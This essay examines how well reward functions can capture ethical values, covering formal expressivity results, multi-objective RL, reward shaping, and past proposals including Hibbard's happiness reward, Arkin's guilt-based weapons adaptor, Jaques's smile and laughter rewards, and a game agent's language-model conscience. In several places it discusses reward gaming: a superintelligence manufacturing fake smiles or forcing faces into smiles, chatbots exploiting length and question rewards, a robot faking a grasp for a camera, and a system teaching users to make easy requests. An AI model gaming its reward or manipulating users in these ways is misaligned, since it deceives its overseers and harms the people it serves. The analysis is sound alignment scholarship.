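Independence conflicts with a common idea of fairness. Suppose a doctor has one kidney and two equally suitable patients, Ann and Bob. She thinks it equally good for either to get it, but better to decide by tossing a coin. Independence rules this out, because it requires a gamble between two equally good outcomes to be exactly as good as each of them. The usual fix is to count the toss as part of the outcome, so that "Bob gets the kidney after a toss" and "Bob gets the kidney because the doctor picked him" are different histories. This works, but the reward then has to depend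 on how the doctor decided as well as who got the kidney.

Continuity implies that a small enough risk of any bad outcome is worth taking for any gain. Suppose a driver prefers a slightly quicker drive to their usual one, and prefers either to killing someone. By continuity, there is some chance of killing someone, above zero, that the quicker drive exactly makes up for. Many people would reject this in principle, although most of them accept a small risk of killing someone when they drive to the shops instead of walking.

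The fifth condition excludes values that depend on the past. On a free evening, someone might reasonably prefer reading at home to driving to the airport, but if they have promised to pick up a friend there, driving is better. The promise reverses the ranking of two futures, which the condition forbids. Gratitude and taking turns work the same way. The remedy is to include the promise in the description of the current situation, so that "evening with a promise outstanding" and "free evening" are different states. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that someone has to anticipate this and build it in.

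### A rule that no per-step reward can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, show how simple a rule can be and still be impossible to express one step at a time. (A "Markov" reward depends only on the latest step.) Suppose an agent passes through two rooms and chooses left or right in each. Its choice in the first room doesn't affect whether it reaches the second. Let a_L and a_R be the rewards for going left and right in the first room, and b_L and b_R the rewards in the second, after any discounting. The four possible policies have these totals:

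always left = a_L + b_L  
always right = a_R + b_R  
left, then right = a_L + b_R  
right, then left = a_R + b_L

The designer wants the agent to be consistent and doesn't mind which direction it chooses, so both of the first two policies should score higher than both of the last two. The first two totals would then have a larger sum than the last two, which is impossible because both sums equal a_L + a_R + b_L + b_R. With rewards of 3 and 1 in the first room and 2 and 5 in the second, for example, the consistent policies score 5 and 6 and the mixed ones score 8 and 3, so both pairs add up to 11.

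The principle that judges should treat like cases alike has the same structure. If two defendants have done exactly the same thing, a judge may be lenient to both or severe to both, but not lenient to one and severe to the other. A reward that scores each sentence separately can't express this principle, whatever numbers it uses.

A reward over whole histories can express this preference by giving 1 if the two choices match and 0 if they don't. Bowling and colleagues show that a reward of this type exists for any preferences that meet the first four conditions. The reward for each step is the amount by which that step improves the history so far. The drawback is the number of histories. Ten choices between left and right produce 1,024 histories, and thirty produce more than a billion, so neither the designer nor the learning algorithm can treat each one separately.

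This matters less for language models than it might seem, because a judge model usually reads the whole reply before scoring it and can penalize contradictions within it. But a judge that sees one conversation at a time can't tell whether the model treats two users alike, so a developer who cares about that has to score conversations in groups.

Permissions cause a milder problem. Suppose two strangers need help and the agent must help at least one, so it may help the first, the second or both. If a per-step reward gives these three policies the same total, then helping each stranger must earn the same as not helping, so helping neither earns that total too. A reward of 1 for each person helped puts helping neither last, but it also ranks helping both above helping one, so training turns a minimum duty into a demand to do as much as possible. Ethicists call good acts that go beyond duty "supererogatory",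 and a per-step reward can't always leave them optional.

Abel and colleagues tested how common such failures are by drawing random sets of acceptable policies in small artificial worlds, typically with four states and three actions, and checking whether any per-step reward could make exactly those policies the best. In nearly every setting, some sets had no such reward, and the share of sets that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. These results show that the two-room case isn't a rare exception, but they don't show what fraction of morality can't be written as a reward, because human values aren't random sets of policies.

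The same paper gives an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists, but it requires a complete description of the environment. Some tasks have a suitable reward in each of two environments, but no single reward that works in both.

### Several values at once

Most systems have a job to do as well as standards to meet. Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, give an agent one reward for its task and another for ethics, multiply the second by an "ethical weight", and add the two. Suppose a rude path to the agent's destination has a task reward of 10, a considerate path has a task reward of 8, and rudeness has an ethical penalty of 1. With an ethical weight of w, the considerate path scores higher when

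8 > 10 − w

so the weight must exceed 2.

In their example, an agent walking to work finds garbage in its way. It can throw the garbage aside, which may hit another pedestrian, or take the time to carry it to a bin. Each of three policies is best for some range of weights.

| Policy | Task total | Ethics total | Best when the weight is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throws the garbage aside regardless | 4.67 | −0.5 | below 5.2 |
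| Avoids hitting anyone | 1.43 | 0.12 | between 5.2 and 7 |
| Always uses the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

The two more ethical policies have equal totals when 0.59 + 0.24w = 1.43 + 0.12w, so the last threshold is w = 7. The researchers set the weight at 7.1, and the agent learned to use the bin. The researchers also prove that a large enough weight always exists in a world with finitely many states and actions, as long as some policy is fully ethical.

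This guarantee is useful, but it holds only for the task rewards the designer used to calculate the weight. If the reward for the rude path later rises from 10 to 100, the weight has to exceed 92. The required weight also depends on how likely the harm is. With the original rewards, if the quick path leads to rudeness with probability p, the average penalty is p times the weight, so the weight has to exceed 2/p. That is 2,000 for a one-in-a-thousand chance, and it grows without limit as the chance shrinks. Someone who believes that no risk of harm, however small, can justify a shortcut is rejecting continuity, and no weighted sum can express that belief for every level of risk.

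The ethics reward adds up penalties for breaking norms and credit for praiseworthy acts, so an agent that hits someone (−1) and then uses the bin (+1) gets the same total as one that does neither. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues avoid this by assuming that some policy both incurs the smallest penalties and earns the most credit, and they leave genuine moral dilemmas aside.

Weighted sums can also miss a sensible compromise. Suppose one policy scores 10 for the task and 0 for ethics, another scores 0 and 10, and a compromise scores 4 and 4. If the task has a weight of 1 and ethics a weight of w, the totals are 10, 10w and 4 + 4w. The compromise beats the first policy only if w is above 1.5, and beats the second only if w is below about 0.67, so no weight gives it the highest total. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) states the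 general rule that trying every set of weights recovers only policies on the outer edge of what is achievable on average.

A defender of weighted sums could reply that tossing a coin each day between the two extremes averages 5 and 5, which beats the compromise on both counts, though each day would be either wholly selfish or wholly selfless. Whether the coin toss is acceptable depends on whether the designer scores each day and averages the scores, or averages each of the two numbers across days and scores the result. If the score is the lower of the two numbers, the coin toss gets 0 by the first method and 5 by the second, while the compromise gets 4 by both. With a weighted sum the two methods always agree, so it can't express a preference for decent behavior every day over decent behavior on average. Recent work on learning people's values from their behavior, such as *Learning the Value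 Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), still assumes that people combine their values linearly.

A designer can also rank the values and give the higher one absolute priority. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) shows that if the designer gives up continuity and keeps the other conditions, an ordered list of numbers replaces the single reward. The agent compares policies by the first number and uses the second only to break a tie, as in alphabetical order. One version includes a "Safety First" condition, under which any chance of a particular catastrophe makes a gamble worse than every safe alternative.

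Strict priority among values is very hard to follow in practice, even when it is easy to endorse. A car that puts safety strictly first would accept a year's delay to reduce the risk of a crash by one in a trillion. Almost every action changes the risk slightly, so two actions are rarely tied on safety and the second value rarely affects the choice. Shakerinava and colleagues mention an earlier algorithm that solves this problem by giving each value some slack, but someone then has to decide how much safety the car may give up, which reintroduces an exchange rate between the values.

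The ranking of values is also a value judgment. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, by Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, applies its approach to a self-driving car with the values of safety, achievement and comfort. The car behaves differently depending on how these values are ranked. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) notes that this line of work counts the agent's own objective as an ethical value, called "achievement", and assumes that it is never ranked first.

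A designer can also set a limit, so that the agent maximizes its task reward while keeping some other total within bounds. Roff recommends constraints on an AI's actions to remedy the faults that reinforcement learning shares with utilitarianism. Limits even work in the two-room example. Suppose the agent gets 1 point for going left in the first room and −1 for going left in the second, and its average total must be exactly 0. Of the four deterministic policies, meaning those that never choose at random, only the two consistent ones meet this requirement. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several rewards together can always single out a chosen set of deterministic policies. The restriction to deterministic policies matters because an agent that tosses a coin in each room also averages 0, although its choices differ half the time.

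A limit on an average can also reverse the ranking of two plans. Suppose that average harm may not exceed 2. Plan A scores 5 on the task with a harm of 1, and plan B scores 8 with a harm of 3, so only A is allowed. Now suppose the agent follows its plan on half of all days and does nothing on the rest. A then averages 2.5 with a harm of 0.5, and B averages 4 with a harm of 1.5, so both are within the limit and B is better. This reversal violates independence, and Bowling and colleagues construct a similar one. The limit lets the agent do more harm on some days because it does none on others, but people who say it is wrong to injure someone usually mean that it is wrong each time.

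Designers can postpone the choice between these methods by keeping the values separate. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this and considers all the policies for which no value can improve without another getting worse. This keeps the trade-offs visible, but the agent can follow only one policy at a time, so someone eventually has to choose which one.

### Different rewards for the same behavior

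When a reward does fit a value, it is never the only one that does. Multiplying every reward by 2 changes nothing about which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a much larger family of changes that are equally harmless. The designer assigns each state s any number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this amount to the reward for moving from s to the next state s′:

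F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole history, the additions nearly all cancel, because each state's potential is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves. If the task ends in a state with a potential of 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. This shifts every policy's total by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

A hospital robot earns 10 points for giving a patient medicine, with no discounting. Its designer assigns a potential of 4 to the patient's bedside and 0 to everywhere else. The robot now earns 4 points for arriving at the bedside and 10 − 4 = 6 for giving the medicine. The total is still 10, but the robot gets some of it earlier, which can speed up learning. If it leaves without giving the medicine, it loses the 4 points, so it can't collect points indefinitely by leaving and returning. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known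 failures of reward shaping to added rewards without matching deductions. They also prove that, apart from rescaling, only potential-based additions are guaranteed to preserve the best policy when the designer knows nothing more about the environment.

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare the original and shaped rewards to an active and a passive sentence that report the same event. The numbers differ, but the meaning, which Abel and Ho take to be the ranking of policies, is the same for practical purposes. People should therefore be cautious about inferring a designer's values from a reward function. Someone who saw 4 points for being at the bedside might conclude that the designer valued keeping patients company, when the designer added those points only to help the robot learn faster.

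Inferring a reward from behavior is no easier. An observer who watches the trained robot can't tell which of the two rewards it learned from. That ambiguity is harmless, because the two rewards favor the same policies even if the hospital changes its layout. Ambiguity can be harmful when two rewards favor the same behavior in training but different behavior when something new appears, like the lava in the inverse reward design example. With people, an observer also has to guess what they believe. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of a shopper, Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from the shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label.

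### Reasons and rankings

Some philosophers object that even a perfect ranking would leave out most of what a value is. It would show that people who value honesty prefer one act to another, but not their reasons.

De Font-Reaulx's main example is Miriam, who gets a flu shot. A utility function can record that she prefers being vaccinated, but not that she wants the vaccine in order to avoid the flu. He proposes calculating the value of an outcome as its intrinsic value plus the difference it makes to other things the person cares about. Suppose that having the flu is worth −100 to Miriam, and that the vaccine reduces her risk from 20% to 5%. If the vaccine has no intrinsic value, it is worth 0.15 × 100 = 15 to her. If she learns that she is already immune, it is worth nothing, but a system that had stored only the value of 15 would keep booking her appointments.

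This objection is strong against learning a flat list of scores, but weaker against rewards in general. De Font-Reaulx himself points out that reinforcement learning already distinguishes reward from expected future reward. A system rewarded for avoiding the flu, with an accurate model of what vaccines do, would stop valuing the vaccine once it no longer helped prevent flu. The system can therefore include reasons of the form "this leads to that" even though the reward doesn't.

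Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from values such as helpfulness, beauty and health, which philosophers call "thick" concepts because they both describe and evaluate. A score expresses only "better," a thin concept that evaluates without describing. Applying a thick concept can take a lot of thought. To judge whether an act was helpful, for example, someone has to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the act contributed to it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a three-stage model of human decisions in which people evaluate the options by each value separately, weigh the values against each other where they can, and then decide. A reward function at best summarizes the second stage, leaving out the judgments that went into it and the cases where people couldn't weigh the values against each other.

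A judge model reduces this problem because it can score a reply by drawing on what it has learned about how people use the word "helpful". Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves suggest that language models may approximate the meaning of such concepts, but the system being trained still receives only the score.

Preferences also change, sometimes because of the system meant to satisfy them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly form their preferences through interaction, so a measure of satisfied preferences can't distinguish a system that respects people's choices from one that shapes what they want. For example, an assistant that gets a reward of 1 whenever the user gets what she asked for can score well by fulfilling difficult requests or by teaching her to make easy ones.

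The main reply is that a reward function was never supposed to contain anyone's reasons. Abel and colleagues distinguish what a task is from how to convey it to a learner. In their example, Alice decides what she wants and then writes a reward that gets Bob to do it. She may know far more about the task than he could represent. Similarly, a parking fine doesn't need to explain why cars shouldn't block fire hydrants, as long as the hydrants stay clear.

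This reply is right about situations that Alice has foreseen. In other situations, reasons matter even to someone who cares only about conduct. A driver who understands why blocking a hydrant is banned will not block one even where no fine applies, unlike a driver who knows only about the fine.

### Values that concern motive

For affective ideals, conduct is only part of what people want. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues acknowledge a related distinction in a footnote, describing a virtue such as generosity as a character trait of someone who truly realizes the corresponding value. Their guarantee covers what the agent does with the garbage, not its character.

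Bowling and colleagues compare policies only by the histories they produce, so two policies that produce the same histories score equally under any reward function. Abel and colleagues give a small example in which this is a problem, because the only acceptable policy differs from an unacceptable one only in a state that the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues exclude preferences between such policies by assumption. This is reasonable for a goal like winning at chess, where it doesn't matter what a player would have done in a position that never came up.

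Compassion depends partly on what someone would do in situations that may never arise. A friend who would abandon you if you became seriously ill is a worse friend than one who would stay, even if you remain healthy all your life. Designers can reveal some of these differences by putting the system in the relevant situation during training, where staying and leaving produce different histories. This works only for situations that designers think of and can stage convincingly.

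Designers could also widen what counts as a history. Bowling and colleagues allow the designer to observe more than the agent does, and their mathematics permits those observations to include measurements of the agent's internal workings. A reward could then depend on why the agent acted as well as on what it did. It would be difficult, though, to find a measurement that still tracked the agent's motive once training had started to raise the measured value.

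Training on a reward that can't express a motive may still produce that motive. When parents praise a child for sharing, they reward only the behavior, yet some of those children grow up generous. Genuine concern for others might be the simplest policy that scores well across many situations, in which case training could find it. But the simplest policy might instead be to predict what the judge likes to see and act accordingly. Abel and colleagues leave open whether reward can induce the right kinds of cognition as well as the right behavior. Their theorems can't answer this question because they describe which policies a reward ranks highest, not what happens inside the system that learns one.

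## What came of earlier proposals to build happiness, guilt or conscience into an objective?

Whether reward can produce good motives as well as good behavior is partly an empirical question. Researchers proposed ways to quantify happiness, guilt and conscience long before anyone trained a language model on human comparisons. Some built working systems, but the most ambitious proposal was never implemented.

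### Wiener's warning

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he argued that before people start a machine that can learn and that acts too fast for them to step in, they had better be sure its purpose is the one they "really desire". One of his examples is a machine that learns to fight wars by playing war games. If the game's rules for winning differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points and sacrifice the country.

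Wiener also recalled the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who makes a broom carry water and nearly drowns because he can't stop it. The apprentice gave the broom a purpose that left out "until the tub is full", and he had no way to interrupt it. Correcting either mistake would have saved him. In a 1964 book, excerpted in The Marginalian (2019), Wiener added that promoting good is fairly easy when friends and enemies stand in two clear lines, but much harder when people have to put the right questions to a machine in advance.

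### Happiness as the reward

Wiener didn't suggest what the purpose should be, but Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, did in *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001). He thought that laws for robots would fail because laws are always ambiguous, and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He wanted to give machines an emotion instead. Engineers would first train simple machines to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into a far more intelligent machine as its reward, positive when people are happy and negative when they are unhappy. The machine would also learn to predict future happiness, and perhaps health and wealth, and those predictions would count toward its reward. Hibbard called this love and expected voters to support laws requiring it, much as they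 support safety rules for cars.

Hibbard himself saw that a machine that maximizes average happiness could learn to let unhappy people die. If three people have happiness scores of 9, 9 and 3, the average is 7, and the death of the third person raises it to 9. His model was a mother who values each of her children and puts her energy where they need it, but he gave no formula for this. He also suggested rewarding the machine when people want its company, so that it would attract them without forcing itself on them. This is close to what companies now call engagement, and a machine can be very good at attracting people without benefiting any of them.

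Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, objected to the measurement itself. He wrote that a euphoria drug would satisfy the reward, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" with happy faces. The machine would seem to work well as long as it was too weak to make them. Hibbard (2003) quotes and answers the objection in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, an email to a public mailing list.

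Hibbard replied that intelligence means predicting the long-term effects of one's behavior, so an intelligent machine would learn that family, freedom, friends and meaningful work make people happy, and that loneliness and drug addiction make them unhappy. He noted that babies start by valuing warmth, milk and smiles, and come to love their mothers. He also said that he valued the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never considered replacing her with a doll and a tape recorder.

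This reply overlooks that a better model of the world helps a machine get more of whatever its reward measures. If the reward comes from a detector, a very good model will include the fact that mannequins set the detector off. Hibbard cares about his wife as well as about the sound, so he wouldn't replace her, but the machine in his proposal has only the detector. He was more convincing when he pointed out that Yudkowsky's argument works against any value that designers define by something observable, and that safety guidelines without such definitions leave everyone free to interpret them as they like.

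The dispute became better known in 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter that asked whether Hibbard's machine would fill the galaxy with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". Hibbard (2006) replied in *Re: Two draft papers* that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a detector better than human eyes, and that such pictures would certainly not fool it. He complained that Yudkowsky had assumed a poor implementation and was criticizing an idea Hibbard had already revised.

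In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky (2008) responded with an argument about learning from examples. An image of two black-or-white pixels can take four forms, and there are 16 ways to sort those four images into smiles and non-smiles. Labeling three of the images still leaves two possible ways to sort all four. An image of 256 by 256 pixels has 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible forms, so any realistic set of labels fits an enormous number of concepts, only some of which include molecular smiley faces.

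By itself this proves little, because children face the same problem and still learn what a smile is. Yudkowsky's more interesting point is that people reject the molecular face because they don't want a galaxy full of such things, and labels on ordinary photographs never had to convey that. People aren't applying a definition of "smile", since most would agree that the *Mona Lisa* is smiling although she is made of paint.

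He also argued that a perfect detector would not be enough. Suppose the machine recognizes exactly the human expressions that Hibbard would call smiles. While it is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, but once it is powerful, it can wire their faces into permanent smiles. This argument doesn't depend on any mistake in recognition, so Hibbard's reply about better detectors doesn't answer it.

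Hibbard was right about recognition, since current AI systems can easily tell a happy person from a drawing of a smiley face. But a system can make this distinction even when its reward doesn't depend on it. For example, the robot that faked a grasp for the camera could have done so even with an accurate model of grasping.

The revised design, from 2004, has two learning processes. One learns to recognize humans and their happiness, and gets its reward when the people it currently recognizes agree with it. The other learns how to act, and its reward is happiness as the first process defines it. This lets the definition change with the world, and people can correct it. Yudkowsky replied that the machine would then manufacture things that resemble programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!" The design does seem vulnerable to this, because the machine's current idea of a human determines whose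 agreement counts. Hibbard (2005), in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, also distinguished pleasure from what psychologists call eudaimonic well-being, roughly a life that goes well, to rule out drugged bliss. Eudaimonic well-being is a better target but much harder to recognize from facial expressions.

### A guilt level for a military robot

In *An ethical adaptor* (2009), Ronald Arkin and Patrick Ulam of the Georgia Institute of Technology, funded by the US Army, wanted a robot to restrain itself after causing harm. In their design, an ethical governor checks each shot against the laws of war before the robot fires. Afterwards, the ethical adaptor updates a number called guilt and disables more of the robot's weapons as that number rises.

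Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, give the details. After firing, the robot compares the damage with what it had predicted. If the damage exceeds the prediction by more than a set amount, it adds

Guilt = a(σ₁β₁ + σ₂β₂ + σ₃β₃ + σ₄β₄ + τ − θ)

to its running total. The βs count four kinds of harm, and each σ is a weight. Friendly casualties have an infinite weight, so a single one brings guilt to its maximum. Noncombatant casualties have a weight of 1, noncombatant casualties beyond what the target's military importance allows have a weight of 50, and excessive damage to civilian buildings has a weight of 25. Human criticism enters through τ, and θ is the robot's guilt threshold. The factor a shrinks as the mission becomes more important, from 1 to 0.75 to 0.5.

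In one simulation, an unmanned helicopter bombs an enemy unit, expecting no civilian harm. Two noncombatants die and a nearby building is badly damaged. Each kind of harm exceeds the prediction by one level, and the mission is of medium importance, so the robot adds

0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

The robot's guilt value passes the threshold for its most destructive weapons, and it loses its guided bombs. It attacks the next target with missiles and again kills more noncombatants than it predicted. The guilt value reaches its maximum of 100, and every weapon shuts down. The robot can still do reconnaissance. Its guilt value never falls in the field, however well it behaves, and only a human operator can override the weapons ban during the mission.

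The two deaths account for 1.5 of the 57.75 points, and the building for 18.75. Most of the rest comes from the robot's underestimate of the casualties. Arkin and colleagues call these weights arbitrary placeholders, so it would be unfair to infer a view about buildings from them. But the emphasis on prediction is part of the design. If the robot expects ten civilian deaths and ten civilians die, the comparison adds no guilt. The governor may block such a shot in advance, but if it allows the shot, the adaptor counts it as a success. The factor for military importance is also odd as an account of guilt. The same bombing, with the same deaths, produces 77 points on a minor mission and 38.5 on a major one.

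The robot also lacks much of what makes up ordinary guilt. According to Emotion Researcher's *The Evolutionary Puzzle of Guilt*, people usually feel guilty about a particular past act that broke a standard and for which they take responsibility. Arkin and colleagues adapted a psychological model that predicts how likely a person is to feel guilty, and turned it into a formula for how much guilt a robot should have. The original model includes judging oneself badly, worrying about the act and wanting to make amends. The robot feels nothing, as they state in a footnote, and it doesn't apologize, help the wounded or work out what went wrong. Their design includes a review after each mission that could turn mistakes into new prohibitions, but they had not built that part.

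Still, the adaptor has a practical advantage over Hibbard's reward. Its guilt value only limits what the robot can do next. Because the robot isn't trained to keep that value low, it has no incentive to avoid looking at the damage or to shift the blame. After an unexpected civilian death, taking away an armed robot's bombs may matter more than making it feel bad.

Arkin and colleagues had no usable model of compassion, and argued that a robot that strictly follows the laws of war already exhibits it, because those laws protect civilians and the wounded. But a soldier can obey the laws while being indifferent to the people they protect, so it would be more accurate to say that compassionate people helped write them. In a later summary, *Moral Emotions for Robots*, Arkin hoped to extend the work to compassion and empathy in robots that care for children and the elderly. The adaptor remained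 a demonstration in simulation, and *Ethical Robots*, in Communications of the ACM, reported that it was unclear whether the US military would ever use Arkin's system.

### Learning from smiles and laughter

Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018) tested something like Hibbard's first step on a much smaller scale. In *Learning via social awareness*, they used people's facial expressions to improve a program that draws simple sketches. In a pilot study, seven people rated sketches higher when their faces showed contentment or amusement (correlations of 0.58 and 0.55) and lower when their faces showed sadness or concentration (−0.41 and −0.58).

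The researchers then recorded 28 people through their webcams as they looked at 334 sketches. The drawing program represents each sketch as a list of 128 numbers. One network learned to predict people's expressions from those numbers, and another learned to adjust the numbers so that the predicted reaction improved. The predicted reaction serves as the reward, although this isn't strictly reinforcement learning.

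Training the program on smiles worked. New viewers looked more amused and less sad at the new sketches than at the old ones. When they had to pick between the two, they chose the new program's sketch 2,843 times and the original's 1,770 times, or about 62% to 38%. The rhinoceroses became recognizable, and the cats gained whiskers and larger, smiling faces.

The researchers also noticed people smiling for reasons unrelated to the quality of the sketches. Some smiled at the idea of an AI drawing pictures, or at their own faces on the screen, and one person smiled broadly at a scribble. The more sketches people saw, the sadder they looked. Smiles still carried enough information to improve a drawing of a crab. Jaques and colleagues also suggested that an AI that seeks expressions of satisfaction will be less likely to act against people's interests. The experiment gives little support for that,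 because a drawing can't easily please people in a way that harms them.

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, collected 14,232 exchanges between people and chatbots and extracted several rewards from the text. These included positive sentiment in the user's reply, the length of the conversation, whether the bot asked questions, and laughter. They measured laughter by counting how often the user typed "ha", so a sarcastic "haha" counted as much as a delighted one.

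A bot that only maximized the combined reward asked a question in every turn and made every turn as long as possible, with lines such as "where did you say to me?" Adding a penalty for drifting from the original language model fixed this. The bots then wrote plausible sentences and became more polite and cheerful. When the researchers trained bots on one reward at a time, the sentiment bot got the highest quality rating, but only 2.47 out of 7. The laughter bot got 1.96.

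*Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up with more data, compared the trained bots with the model they had started from. Quality and empathy are scored out of 7. The last column combines signs of a positive reaction from the user, such as sentiment and laughter, with 0 as the average.

| Bot | Quality | Empathy | Users' positive reactions |
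|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.65 | 3.08 | −0.04 |
| Combined rewards, first version | 2.23 | 2.28 | 0.10 |
| Combined rewards, second version | 1.98 | 2.40 | 0.25 |
| Reward for the bot's own positive sentiment | 1.90 | 3.20 | 0.14 |
| Reward for not repeating itself | 2.48 | 3.65 | 0.05 |

The bots with the combined rewards drew more positive reactions than the original model, but people rated them worse at conversation and less empathetic. Among the bots with a single reward, the one that learned to sound positive got the most positive reactions and the lowest quality rating, perhaps because people are often nice to someone cheerful even when the conversation is dull. The highest empathy rating went to a bot whose reward had nothing to do with emotion, perhaps because someone who repeats themselves doesn't seem to be listening. Each rating comes from only about 40 responses, so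 some of these differences may be chance. Jaques and colleagues attributed the low quality partly to repetition, which may have come from the limited data, and concluded that their rewards probably didn't cover everything that makes a conversation good.

These chatbots were tiny by current standards. Developers of language models kept the penalty for drifting from the original model, but they mostly stopped using laughter as a reward and instead train reward models on people's explicit comparisons. Users' emotions have since been used as a reward again, with language models simulating the users.

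### An artificial conscience

Arkin's laboratory described its aim as "an artificial conscience". *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) used the same phrase for a system that plays text adventure games, in which the player types commands such as "open door" and reads what happens. The researchers had students spend six months marking every morally significant event in the source code of 25 games from the 1980s, which ran to over 400,000 lines. Each harmful act got a severity from 1 to 3, with theft at 2 and murder at 3.

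The games' own points were a poor guide to morality. One game rewards the player for gruesomely killing a lizard, and another punishes torture no more than it punishes ruffling leaves. In expert playthroughs, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral.

The agent in the experiments used a language model to suggest commands and reinforcement learning to estimate how many future points each would earn. A second language model, trained on everyday moral judgments, served as the conscience. It read each command as a sentence, such as "I steal the lamp." If it scored the sentence as immoral enough, the agent subtracted 10 from the command's estimated value, a penalty large enough to work as a ban. For example, if stealing the lamp were worth 3 and asking for it 1, the penalty would lower stealing to −7, and the agent would ask.

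| Agent | Immorality per game | Share of game completed |
|---|---|---|
| No conscience | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Conscience lowers the action's value | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Conscience lowers the reward | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Perfect knowledge lowers the action's value | 0.13 | 3.52% |

The conscience reduced immorality, the total severity of harm to others, by 39% with almost no loss of progress. Immorality fell in 22 of the 25 games, and two of them account for about half of the total drop. Most of the remaining harm came from the language model's mistakes, as shown by comparison with the last row, which uses the students' own annotations instead of the model. The model answered only 63.4% of questions correctly on a hard test of moral judgment.

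Lowering the reward worked less well, but the comparison isn't quite fair because that version subtracted only 0.5 points for an immoral act, which would still leave stealing the lamp well ahead in the example above. Hendrycks and colleagues note that penalizing the reward has the advantage that it can account for an action's consequences. The version that lowers the action's value scores only the command, so "I pull the lever" would seem harmless regardless of what the lever does.

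An agent that completes less than 4% of a game can also easily avoid sacrificing progress. The expert players finished the games and scored 14.12 for immorality, even though their routes included few unnecessary immoral acts. Some puzzles apparently require an immoral act, so an agent completely barred from such acts would get stuck.

The moral classifier in this experiment was an early language model. Developers now train systems on scores from much more capable judge models, which can read the whole conversation. This solves much of the problem of the innocent-sounding lever, but it also rewards the system for finding what the judge misses.

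### What each proposal measured

| Proposal | What it was meant to secure | What it measured | A case where they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hibbard | People's happiness | Faces, voices and body language | A widow smiles to reassure her children |
| Arkin and Ulam | Restraint after doing harm | Harm beyond the prediction | Ten civilians die, as predicted |
| Jaques and colleagues, sketches | Drawings people like | Expressions on a webcam | A man smiles at his own face |
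| Jaques and colleagues, dialogue | Good conversation | Positive words and typed laughter | A polite user humors a dull bot |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Action that avoids harm | Whether a command sounds immoral | "I pull the lever" floods a village |

These measures are all reasonable evidence in ordinary circumstances, but whether a system gains from their errors depends on how it uses them. Hibbard's machine and Jaques's chatbots try to raise their scores, so they benefit from any way of producing smiles or cheerful replies, including ways that make nobody happier. The guilt level and the conscience mainly block actions, so Arkin and Ulam's robot gains nothing by falsifying its guilt reading, and the game-playing agent benefits from the classifier's mistakes only where a harmful command also earns points.

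Blocking harmful actions also can't make a system do good. A robot that never fires keeps its guilt at zero even if civilians nearby are bleeding to death. The game-playing agent's conscience doesn't block "I go north", even when the agent is walking away from someone who needs help.

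## What is compassion, and which parts of it can be measured?

To make an agent turn back for someone who needs help, a reward would have to encourage something like compassion, so its designer needs to know what compassion consists of.

*Compassion* (Goetz, Keltner and Simon-Thomas, 2010) defines compassion as a feeling that comes from seeing someone suffer and makes the observer want to help. Many psychologists accept something close to this, but they disagree about whether compassion is a passing emotion, a motive or a lasting trait. *Dimension-Specific Attentional Sensitivity in Fears of Compassion* points out that the choice of definition affects what researchers measure. For example, a passing emotion might show in someone's heart rate, but a trait should show in years of conduct.

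### Compassion and its neighbors

Suppose a woman hears the man next door crying. If she feels sad with him, or works out what he is feeling, that is empathy. If the sound upsets her so much that she puts on headphones, psychologists call it empathic distress. If she feels sorry for him and slightly superior, it is pity. If she is concerned about him and wants to help, it is compassion. If she speaks to him in a friendly voice, she shows warmth, but warmth describes only her manner, and a salesperson who has no concern for him can show it too.

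Empathy doesn't require suffering, since people can also share someone's joy. Singer and Klimecki-Lenz (2014), in *Empathy and compassion*, add that an empathetic person knows that the feeling belongs to someone else. Without that knowledge, sharing a feeling is only emotional contagion, which babies already show when they catch one another's moods. Philosophers as well as psychologists have found it hard to distinguish compassion from pity. According to *Explorations into the nature and function of compassion*, Nietzsche and Schopenhauer disagreed about compassion partly because Nietzsche took it for a kind of pity. Compassion also differs from kindness. Remembering a friend's birthday is kind but not compassionate, while refusing to lend money to a gambler may be compassionate even if it doesn't seem kind.

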